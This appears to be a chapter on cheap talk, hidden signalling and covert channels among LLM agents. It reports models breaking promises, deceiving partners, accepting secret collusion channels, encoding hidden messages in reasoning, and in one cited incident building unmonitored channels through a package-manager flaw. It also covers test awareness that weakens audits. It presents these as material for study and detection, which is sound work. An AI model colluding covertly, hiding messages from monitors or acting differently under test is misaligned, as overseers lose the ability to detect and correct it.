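In the earlier games, partners won and lost together, so a sender had no reason to mislead its partner. When each player has its own score, the receiver must decide whether to believe a message as well as how to read it. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and the sender can promise one thing and do another without a penalty.

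### When a free message is worth believing

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them. The table shows one hunter's score.

| Own choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both hunt hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will choose stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better only if p is above two thirds. If both hunters think p is below two thirds, they will both hunt hare and get 2 points each instead of 4.

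Suppose Ann can first send one bit, "stag" or "hare". If she says "stag" and Bob believes her, his best choice is stag, and so is hers if she expects him to believe her. They then both choose stag and get 4 points each instead of 2.

The economist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this argument in 1990. If Ann has decided to play safe and hunt hare, she scores 3 when Bob hunts stag and 2 when he hunts hare. She therefore wants him to hunt stag whatever she plans to do, so she has a reason to say "stag" even when she plans to hunt hare. She loses that reason to mislead him if hunting hare scores the same whatever he does.

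The problem is worse in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Ann again wants Bob to cooperate whatever she plans, so she promises to cooperate either way, and her one-bit message gives him no information. Even if he believed her, he would score more by defecting.

Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium when messages are uninformative and receivers ignore them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk always allows this outcome, but that it can be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, and that repeated play can make it credible. Experiments with people fit this account. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) found that messages improved results when both players gained from the better outcome but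 otherwise helped little. This was true whether one player or both sent messages.

### One word among four hunters

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026) tested cheap talk in a stag hunt with four models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunted stag, each scored 10. Otherwise, those who hunted hare scored 3 and those who hunted stag scored nothing. The models played three rounds. In one version, each player first broadcast a single word of its choice to the group.

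Aumann's objection is weak here, because hare is worth 3 whatever the others do. But stag is risky. It has a higher expected payoff than hare only if the chance that all three others choose stag is above 30 percent. If they choose independently with equal probability, each must choose stag more than about 67 percent of the time.

The paper reports that the word raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 percent, but the true figure is probably twice as high. For groups of two same-family pairs of models, the paper's table gives 50 percent cooperation with the word. Its text gives 100 percent and an average score of 30 over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone hunted stag every time. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the first paper, also gives the first paper's overall result as 96.7 percent. Counting each broadcast as a choice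 other than stag would produce exactly this halving.

Pairs from the same family cooperated 52.2 percent of the time without exchanging a word, so shared habits may explain part of their cooperation.

The two versions also differed in their prompts, as well as in whether players sent a word. Players with the channel were told to send a message that would help them "coordinate with others", and were later asked whether the words signalled an intent to cooperate. Players without it were asked to consider the risk of coordination failure and told there would be ten rounds, although the paper gives the length as three. A better control would be to ask every player for a word but not show it to the others.

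### How much the word carried

A word chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry 13.3 bits, but the players used far less. "Stag" made up 73 percent of messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou mention three alternatives, "together", "cooperate" and "hunt", but don't give a full count. If these three had made up the rest in equal shares, the choice of word would have carried about 1.3 bits. Transcripts from the follow-up also include "commit", "pledge" and "coordinate".

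Most of this variety comes from words that mean much the same thing. If players hunted stag 96.7 percent of the time, an observer's uncertainty about any one choice was about 0.21 bits, so a word can't have revealed more than that about its sender's choice. Players who always say "stag" and always hunt it send zero bits by this measure. They can still do better than players with no channel, because the word makes stag the choice everyone expects.

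How the prompt describes the channel can matter more than which words players see. In five-round games, El Mir and colleagues hid some of the words so that each player saw only those of its two neighbours. All four players hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds when the prompt mentioned this, and in every round when it didn't. But the first prompt also included a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, and the second also left out the number of players. Even when everyone saw every word, the group succeeded in 70 percent of rounds with the first kind of prompt and 100 percent with the second.

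### When the word is a lie

El Mir and colleagues also replaced one player with a program that always said "stag" and hunted hare, so the group could never succeed. The other players chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round and 43 percent in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and averaged 2.42 points a round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying and averaged 0.45. After four betrayals, Qwen still reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might indicate "a growing trust".

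GPT-4o had the opposite problem. In one line-up, it hunted hare in the first round of 8 out of 13 games, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these games, it treated differences in how the others capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried cheap talk in a game with a stronger conflict of interest. Four players put tokens into a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Players could also pay to reduce each other's scores. With messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but average scores fell by 31 percent because others exploited and punished players who signalled cooperation. When the multiplier was 4, each token returned in full to its giver, so players lost nothing by contributing and their interests no longer conflicted. In that version, messages raised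 contributions from 55 to 100 percent.

Repeated play can make promises informative even in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents play 30 rounds with free-text messages, while a program reversed 10 percent of their moves at random. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next intended move, which is at most 1 bit. Messages revealed 0.49 bits when agents were told only to maximise their own score, and 0.50 bits when they were told not to deceive. When agents were told to deceive, their messages revealed 0.02 bits and they broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate.

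Messages also helped the score-maximising agents recover from reversed moves. After both players had defected, such an agent returned to cooperation 22 percent of the time with messages and 9 percent without. A partner in this game can punish a liar by defecting, but that is harder when a whole group shares the benefit of cooperation. In a four-player game with a shared resource, a single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round with messages and 3.76 without.

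Single-round games give players no such reason to be honest. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play six such games and told each model what it had publicly announced it would do. The models broke these promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios. They did so 72.9 percent of the time when it would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when it would benefit the model at the group's expense. But the researchers wrote the announcements, so the study doesn't show how often models make promises they intend to break.

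### Ten numbers instead of a sentence

In all these experiments, an observer could read the messages. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested whether agents could coordinate through numbers with no agreed meaning. Two GPT-4o agents, each given a cooperative or a selfish personality, played four games:

- the stag hunt, with the scores in the table above
- a prisoner's dilemma scored in points lost, in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector nothing
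- Harmony, in which cooperating is always better
- Snowdrift, in which a player should cooperate if the other won't (although the scores printed in the paper make this a second prisoner's dilemma)

Depending on the condition, the agents exchanged English messages, ten numbers meant as a message, or nothing. In one control condition, they wrote ten numbers for no stated purpose, and in another they received ten random numbers from a program. Each condition that used numbers had a decimal and a hexadecimal version. Buscemi and colleagues ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games for each combination of personalities and condition.

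Ten decimal digits can carry 33 bits, far more than an agent needs to announce one of two moves. But the agents repeated a few numbers, and the one they sent most often was usually the score for mutual cooperation.

| Game | Score if both cooperate | Share of numbers equal to it, one round | Share, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 5 | 65% | 83% |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 33% | 36% |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 25% | 45% |
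| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 (lost) | 42% | 37% |

An agent that sends 4 in the stag hunt may be naming the outcome it wants, as it would by saying "stag". But 0 was also common, and it could be a score or one of the two values in a yes-or-no code. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 1 together made up 82 percent of the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how the agents chose and interpreted the numbers. The hexadecimal messages varied much more, and no symbol made up more than 7 percent of them in single-round games.

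The numbers had little consistent effect on play. In single-round stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas between a cooperative and a selfish agent, cooperation fell when the agents exchanged messages, whether in decimals or in English. English raised cooperation between two selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but numbers didn't. Communication made little difference in Harmony and none in Snowdrift.

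In the last round of the ten-round games, English led to more cooperation than any other condition when a cooperative agent met a selfish one in the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma. Numbers generally led to less cooperation than English, at similar levels whether or not the agents meant them as messages. The agents knew which round was last, and a selfish player has least reason to keep a promise then. Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed over all ten rounds. Changes in the games with decimal messages had a correlation of 0.49 with those in the English games, compared with 0.44 for games with no messages, a very small gain.

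The paper's main evidence that the agents used a code is that numbers they wrote as messages were less random than numbers they wrote for no purpose. On a scale where 1 is completely random, decimal messages in single-round games scored between 0.39 and 0.54, while the numbers written for no purpose scored about 0.96. But low randomness alone doesn't show that a message carries information, because an agent that always sent ten 5s would score 0 and tell its partner nothing.

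The controls separate the effect of asking agents to communicate from the effect of having numbers in the prompt, but they don't show whether the numbers work as a code or merely accompany a strategy. A selfish agent might write zeros and then defect, while its partner ignores the zeros and defects for its own reasons. An experimenter could test this by swapping messages between games, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the receivers' choices change. The study also used only one model, which Buscemi and colleagues chose because its play was already close to what game theory predicts.

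### Accepting a secret channel

The agents in that study used numbers because the researchers told them to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered 12 models two optional tools, one of them a secret channel to another player. The models played a bluffing game called Liar's Bar and a resource-sharing game called Cleanup. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, even though the offer described them as unfair to the other players. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, they accepted the channel 58 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. A warning about ethics cut acceptance to 16 percent or less for most of the larger models.

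Newer models are also sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6 percent of the time when the offer called it unfair and every time when it didn't. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel unless it was told that an evaluator could inspect its decision. Its acceptance rate then fell to 20 percent, and all of those acceptances came from one of the five wordings tested.

The high acceptance rates may be weak evidence that the models prefer secrecy. The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones, open to every player, at least 95 percent of the time, so they may accept any tool that looks useful. Accepting a ready-made channel is also much easier than finding a partner and building a code without one.

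## How to test a record of play for a hidden convention

The low randomness of the ten-number strings that GPT-4o agents sent each other couldn't show whether they were using a code. A better test needs a full record of what each agent knew, sent and did in every round. From this record, an auditor must determine whether the signals carried information about something the sender knew, and whether the partner acted on them. Unlike Eve in Decrypto, the auditor can do both without decoding the signals.

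### Measuring what a signal carries

Mutual information compares how often each combination of secret and signal occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) × log2 [ p(s, m) / (p(s) × p(m)) ]

Here p(s, m) is the share of rounds with secret s and signal m, p(s) is the share with secret s, p(m) is the share with signal m, and the sum covers every pair of secret and signal.

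Suppose Alice has a yes-or-no secret and a light. Over 100 rounds, the secret is "yes" 50 times and the light is on 50 times. The two agree in 80 rounds, counting "on" as "yes".

| Secret | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40 | 10 |
| No | 10 | 40 |

If the light were independent of the secret, each cell would hold about 25 rounds. Each cell with 40 rounds adds 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.25), or 0.271 bits, and each cell with 10 subtracts 0.132. The four cells total 0.28 bits a round. A light that always matched the secret would carry 1 bit a round, so one that matches it 80 percent of the time carries just over a quarter as much.

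The chi-squared test shows whether chance could explain the pattern. For each cell, the auditor squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. Here each cell gives 15²/25 = 9, for a total of 36. If the signals were independent, the total would exceed 3.84 in only 5 percent of records and would reach 36 in about two records per billion.

The rate of agreement alone can mislead. If the secret is "yes" 90 percent of the time and the light is independently on 90 percent of the time, the two agree in 82 percent of rounds, even though the light carries no information about the secret. If the two agree in only 20 of 100 evenly split rounds, the light carries the same 0.28 bits as before, because Alice is using the reverse code.

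Estimates from short records also tend to be too high. With two secrets, two signals and 100 rounds, independent play gives an average estimate of about 0.007 bits. With ten secrets and ten signals, the average is more than half a bit, so an auditor could report twice as much information as in the example when there is none. To guard against this, an auditor can shuffle the secrets among the rounds many times and see how high the estimate gets by chance.

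### How many rounds it takes

Weak codes take much longer to detect. The table shows roughly how many rounds an auditor needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a yes-or-no code, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Information per round | Rounds in which signal and secret agree | Rounds needed, one signal tested | Rounds needed, 1,000 signals tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 bits | 80% | 20 | 60 |
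| 0.1 bits | 68% | 57 | 173 |
| 0.01 bits | 56% | 570 | 1,730 |
| 0.001 bits | 52% | 5,700 | 17,300 |

The last column is for an auditor who doesn't know where to look and tests 1,000 features of the agents' behaviour. Testing each at the 5 percent level would produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent and only triples the number of rounds needed. Alternatively, the auditor can search one part of the record for a likely code and test only that code on the rest.

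These figures assume that the rounds are independent. If the secret and the light both stay the same for ten rounds at a time, 100 rounds contain only about ten independent observations.

### Signals that nobody reads

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's messages change its behaviour.

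It seems natural to assume that nobody would signal unless somebody listened, but Lowe and colleagues found a counterexample. They trained pairs of small neural networks on games in which each player could send one of four messages before choosing between two actions. The payoffs changed at random every round. The messages tracked the senders' own next actions, with a mutual information of 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it, the figure was 0.198. (The paper seems to use natural logarithms, which would make both figures about 0.29 bits, close to the example above.)

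The partner can't have learned anything from the scrambled messages. The pattern arose because each network computed its message and its action from the same internal layers, which left the two related by accident. When the researchers gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, the figure fell to 0.028.

A direct way to measure listening is to change the message, keep everything else the same and check whether the partner's choice changes. In one study, the message made almost no difference in 89 percent of games with two actions and 99.9 percent of games with eight.

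An auditor who only compares messages with the partner's actions can also miss that the partner is listening. Suppose Alice always announces her move truthfully and Bob always picks the best reply, but the payoffs change between rounds so that each reply to a given move is best half the time. Bob uses every message, yet his actions look independent of the messages over the whole record. The auditor can see the dependence only by comparing rounds with the same payoffs.

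### Separating a signal from a shared habit

The main difficulty with language models is that copies of one model behave alike even without communicating, as the matching games with no channel showed. Suppose two copies read the same document each round, and half the documents are urgent. Alice turns on her light for 90 percent of urgent documents and 10 percent of the others. Bob, who can't see the light, approves documents at the same rates. The light and Bob's decision agree 82 percent of the time, and their mutual information is 0.32 bits, which is more than in the example of a real signal.

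An auditor who can't rerun the game can still condition on the shared input by calculating the mutual information separately for urgent and other documents, then averaging the two results, weighted by how common each kind is. In this example the average is zero. But the method works only for inputs that the auditor has recorded and thought to check, and each split of the record leaves fewer rounds in each group.

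If the auditor can run new rounds, it is better to randomise the secret. A coin toss decides what Alice knows, and only she sees the result. Nothing in Bob's training or instructions can depend on the coin, so if his actions match it more often than chance, information has travelled from Alice to Bob. Swapping the target word in the description game worked similarly.

The auditor can run this test without knowing which channel the agents used, which is useful because the record may not include that channel. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites a security incident in which agents confined to isolated environments exploited a flaw in a package manager (a tool for installing software) to build unmonitored communication channels.

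To test whether a particular signal carried the information, the auditor can replace it with one drawn at random from those Alice usually sends. If Bob's success falls to chance, he was relying on that signal, and otherwise he has another source. When a real code gives 80 percent success, about 40 rounds with the real signal and 40 with a random one are enough to show the difference. Lowe and colleagues warn against simply removing the messages, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

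Finally, the auditor can give Alice's signals to a different partner. A fresh copy of Bob has the same habits but no memory of earlier rounds, while another developer's model also lacks that memory and has different habits. The table shows what the auditor should expect if Alice's secret is random.

| Test | Bob ignores the signal | Code built during play | Code based on the model's habits | Code that any reader knows |
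|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Chance | High | High | High |
| Random signal | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Fresh copy of Bob | Chance | Falls | High | High |
| Different model | Chance | Falls | Falls | High |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because a different model may be worse than Bob at reading signals in general. The auditor should first check that it does as well as Bob on signals with an openly stated meaning.

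### Groups of agents

In a group, a dependence may appear only when the auditor considers several agents together. Suppose Alice and Bob each set a light at random, and Carol acts exactly when the two lights differ. Neither light alone carries information about what Carol does, but together they determine it. Information theorists call this synergy.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. They played the earlier number game, in which the target is hidden and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". The agents couldn't see each other's numbers and didn't know the size of the group.

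Riedl compared the real records with two kinds of shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent made each guess, destroying any stable roles. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, preserving each agent's own pattern but breaking the alignment between them. To limit the upward bias in short records, Riedl sorted the guesses into only two categories and added half a count to every cell.

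One test checked whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did. Only about 3.5 percent of groups passed at the 5 percent level, no more than expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the results from all 600 groups, they were extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p below 10⁻¹⁶). So the method can detect a tendency across many groups, but an auditor with only one group's record would usually find nothing.

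A second measure was how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error. It was clearly above zero only when the prompt gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do. Groups with this prompt did not win significantly more often than other groups.

These agents had no way to send messages, so the coordination came from their habits and the feedback they all received. Riedl notes that much simpler systems also show synergy. A positive result is therefore a reason to test the group further with random secrets and replaced signals, but it isn't evidence of a code.

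### Comparing two readers

When agents write free text, the auditor may not know which features could be signals. The classical way to detect steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary, is to compare the suspicious text with text known to be innocent. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that this is circular for the reasoning that language models write, because identifying innocent examples already requires a way to detect hidden content.

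One method compares the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model with similar abilities that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the message minus the sentinel's gain. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1.

Suppose both readers guess a yes-or-no secret correctly 50 percent of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 80 percent of the time and the sentinel 60 percent. Their gains are 30 and 10 points, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67, which means that two thirds of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the sentinel.

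Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to track a series of coin flips using codewords in their written reasoning. One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model was the receiver of its own reasoning.

| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the sentinel uses | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
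| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Four | Four | About 0 |

The sentinel lacks two codewords in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps are very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how well a sentinel reads rather than infer it from the size of the code. Giving the sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because the sentinel more often worked out what the codewords meant.

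The choice of sentinel matters most when the code depends on shared habits. After Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, they found smaller gaps with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with sentinels based on GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read the cipher, though stricter safeguards in the newer model could also explain the difference. If the sentinel is a copy of the receiver, a code that any copy would understand produces no gap.

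The method also does not detect codes that everyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, lenders had rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one. When the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, it learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone. The sentinel also used the tone, and both readers predicted 88 percent of decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap. An auditor worried about discrimination would still want to detect such a code, and could do so by changing only the nationality on applications.

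To use the method, an auditor must be able to show both readers the same message and observe their responses without real-world consequences. The message must also take effect during the test, because if the receiver would use the information only much later, the gap could be zero even though the message contained a code.

### Looking inside the models

Some auditors can also examine a model's internal activity, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to recognise a particular state. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* applies probes to groups of agents. Probes trained on agents that were told to collude worked only partly when collusion emerged without instructions. The paper also argues that no known statistic is best in every situation, so an auditor will probably need several.

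A probe may also have learned to recognise the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, if every colluding agent in its training data was given that instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) addresses this by including agents that received the same instruction and refused. In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the model's weights so that no prompt mentioned it. The probes still identified the colluding agents, even from messages the agents wrote before saying anything suspicious in public.

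Auditors need a different method when they can see only the agents' outputs, such as the bids that competing firms' agents submit on a procurement platform. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) tests a detector that looks for statistical traces of a hidden channel without assuming a particular code or trying to decode the channel. The detector is tested against an opponent that keeps changing its code, which is harder than testing it against one that uses a fixed code.

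### A one-bit code at the bridge table

In bridge, partners may exchange information through their bids and the cards they play, but not through how they place the cards. Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, two leading professionals, played 13 matches for Monaco at the 2014 European Championships. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of some of these matches and noticed that the pair sometimes placed the first card of a hand vertically and sometimes horizontally. She suspected that a vertical card meant the player held an unseen ace, king or queen in that suit.

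The professional player Kit Woolsey tested a slightly broader version of the rule on ten matches, and it fitted 82 of 85 opening cards, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018). Nicholas Hammond, an expert for the league, then applied Mevius's simpler rule to 112 opening cards from all 13 matches.

| Card position | Unseen ace, king or queen | None |
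|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 42 | 5 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 |

The rule fits 104 of the 112 cards, with a chi-squared value of about 81. Each card carried about 0.61 of the 0.97 bits needed to know whether the player held such a card. Hammond put the odds of a match this close occurring by chance at about 1 in 700 billion billion.

The players' experts objected that the league had tested the rule on the same matches it had used to find it. One of them called this "fishing for a hypothesis". Greg Lawler, another of the league's experts, replied that even if people had tried a million codes, the chance that any would fit Woolsey's 85 cards so well was below 1 in 100 million. The league also tested the rule on the seven matches that Mevius hadn't used. The league excluded four cards, and the rule fitted all 59 others. It also fitted 19 of 20 cards from a 2013 tournament.

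In July 2016, the league banned the players from its events for five years as individuals and for life as a pair. They appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where a majority of the three arbitrators overturned the decision in January 2018.

The court required "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt that becomes stricter as the accusation becomes more serious. Hammond and Lawler had both concluded that the evidence proved signalling beyond reasonable doubt. The majority found that the evidence didn't meet even the court's lower standard, and didn't accept that the league had proved the placement was non-random.

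The majority noted that at least 15 cards lay diagonally and that the rule failed for eight, so the code would sometimes have misled a partner. This is a weak statistical argument, because an unreliable code still carries information and the figure of 0.61 bits already accounts for the eight failures. Even if all 15 diagonal cards counted as further failures, the rule would fit 89 of 112 cards, about the same rate as 80 in 100. The majority had better reason to reject calculations that left out the unclear cards. It also found the 2013 videos too poor to judge reliably.

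But the court also had to decide whether the players had a prearranged method and used it to exchange information. The tiny probability of such a match occurring by chance is not the probability that the players were innocent. Marjolaine Viret, an expert for the players, called confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. Even if chance is ruled out, the match could have another explanation, such as an unconscious habit, although the league argued that the players had not offered one.

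In Lowe and colleagues' terms, the card counts were strong evidence of signalling, but the evidence of listening was weak. The players' bridge expert reviewed more than 50 hands and said that in five of them even an average player who knew the code would have played differently. The league's expert reviewed no more than ten. Nobody could replay the hands with the cards turned at random to see whether the partner's play changed.

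The court said its ruling didn't mean the players were innocent, a passage the league quoted in its notice, *CAS Judgement released on Fantoni-Nunes appeal* (2018). The league still kept them out of its events, as the Dutch bridge publication IMP reported in *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018). A tribunal of the Italian federation had considered much the same pattern and reached the opposite conclusion to the court's. It decided that the match between cards and hands was deliberate and banned both players for three years, according to *Fantunes FIGB Sentence*, on the bridge site Neapolitan Club. That ban ended on appeal after the court's ruling, Neapolitan Club later reported.

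### When the agents recognise the test

Language models often have reason to think that someone is testing them for a code, unlike the bridge players at a championship. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

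A negative result is weaker evidence that there is no code if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a pair has a code. The test detects a code in use 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The table shows how likely a code is after the test, depending on how often a pair with a code stops using it when tested.

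| Pair stops using its code in tests | Chance of a code after a negative result | Chance of a code after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 94% |
| Half the time | 38% | 89% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, a negative result loses much of its value, but a positive one is still strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, similarly recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in general as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it believed the situation was simulated. In the last row, the test can't distinguish pairs with a code from pairs without one.

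The 96 percent figure doesn't show which row applies, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still act as usual. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to showing this. In 43 percent of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction also matters for cooperation games, because a model that takes a game for a test of teamwork may try harder to find a code than it would in ordinary work. A positive result may therefore overstate how often models coordinate outside tests.

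Written reasoning that never mentions a code is also weak evidence that there isn't one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing AISI's research, reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the report on that research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

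An auditor can reduce the problem by applying the random-secret test to ordinary work. They could, for example, vary a harmless detail that only one agent sees, such as the order of two items in a file, and check whether another agent's actions depend on it. The task would look much like any other. Detecting a code that carries 0.01 bits per task would still take about 570 tasks.

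## How much harm a very small channel allows

An auditor who can't find every hidden code can still limit how many bits agents can send. Computer security researchers have long asked whether this also limits the harm agents can do.

### A secret in the bill

The question goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In the paper, a customer gives confidential data to a program, the service, that someone else owns. The service might do its job correctly and still pass the data to the service's owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson wanted to prevent such leaks from any program, whatever its author intended. He thought the operating system could stop the service from leaking data through files. But the owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can encode information in it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce the leak to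 "a few bits or tens of bits".

To remove the leak completely, the customer has to determine the bill. In a method Lampson called masking, the customer calculates the amount from published prices, much as a company does in a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees. Some other channels, such as a program's effect on the speed of the computer it runs on, are harder to block. For customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of these channels instead.

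The US Defense Department's standard for secure computers, the Orange Book, includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It defines a covert channel as one that a program can use to pass information in violation of the system's security policy. The guideline classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high and a rate below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. But at 1 bit per second, a program could send 86,400 bits in a day, or answer a yes-or-no question in one second.

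In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) objected that slowing a channel down only delays the leak. In one of their examples, a channel delivers a bit about every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. A spy who keeps requesting the same yes-or-no answer and accepts the majority result can be 99 percent sure of it after about five hours.

Capacity can also be misleading because engineers often define it as a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two to send its second, four to send its third, and so on. Its long-run rate is zero, but it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. They propose also considering how long a message a channel can leak, and how quickly and accurately it can do so.

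### What a limit on bits guarantees

Limiting the number of possible signals gives a firmer guarantee. A k-bit signal has at most 2^k possible values, so seeing it multiplies the chance of correctly guessing a secret by at most 2^k. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove a general version of this result in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*.

One bit can at most double the owner's chance of guessing right. Suppose the owner's best guess without a signal is right with probability g. With one bit, the owner sees one of two possible bills and has a guess for each. The probability that the first bill arrives and its guess is right is at most g, because no fixed guess is right more often than that. The same is true of the second bill, so the owner guesses right with probability at most 2g. With k bits there are 2^k possible bills, so the probability is at most 2^k × g.

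| Secret | Chance of guessing it blind | Limit after 1 bit | Limit after 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact, both answers equally likely | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| One of 1,000 equally likely names | 0.1% | 0.2% | 100% |
| A random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.02% | 10.24% |
| A random 128-bit encryption key | 2^−128 | 2^−127 | 2^−118 |

One bit can therefore reveal the yes-or-no fact, but it leaves the key safe. If 128 bills each carried one bit, together they could reveal the whole key.

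The guarantee covers every fact that depends on the customer's data, even if the customer doesn't know which one the owner wants. Issa and colleagues show that it still holds if the owner chooses the fact after seeing the signal.

But this bound on the receiver's accuracy doesn't hold if k limits only mutual information, which is an average. In the auditing example, a light that matched an evenly balanced secret 80 percent of the time carried 0.28 bits of mutual information. Using that figure for k would give a bound of about 61 percent, although the receiver is right 80 percent of the time. Maximal leakage, the measure Issa and colleagues propose, is 0.68 bits here and gives the correct 80 percent.

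Channels with similar mutual information can give the receiver very different chances of guessing a secret. Suppose one channel reveals the first 17 bits of every 128-bit key, while another reveals one key in eight completely and sends the same signal for all the others. The second carries slightly less mutual information (16.2 bits compared with 17), but it gives the receiver at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the key, compared with 1 in 2^111 for the first.

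### Spending the bit on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a small leak need not mean small harm if the programs at both ends are strategic, meaning that they can use shared knowledge of the world to reason about what to send and how to read it.

In his version of Lampson's problem, the service calculates the bill with a complicated program that the customer can't inspect or run. She can check only that the amount looks plausible, so masking is no longer possible. The only guarantee she has left is a limit on how many bits leak.

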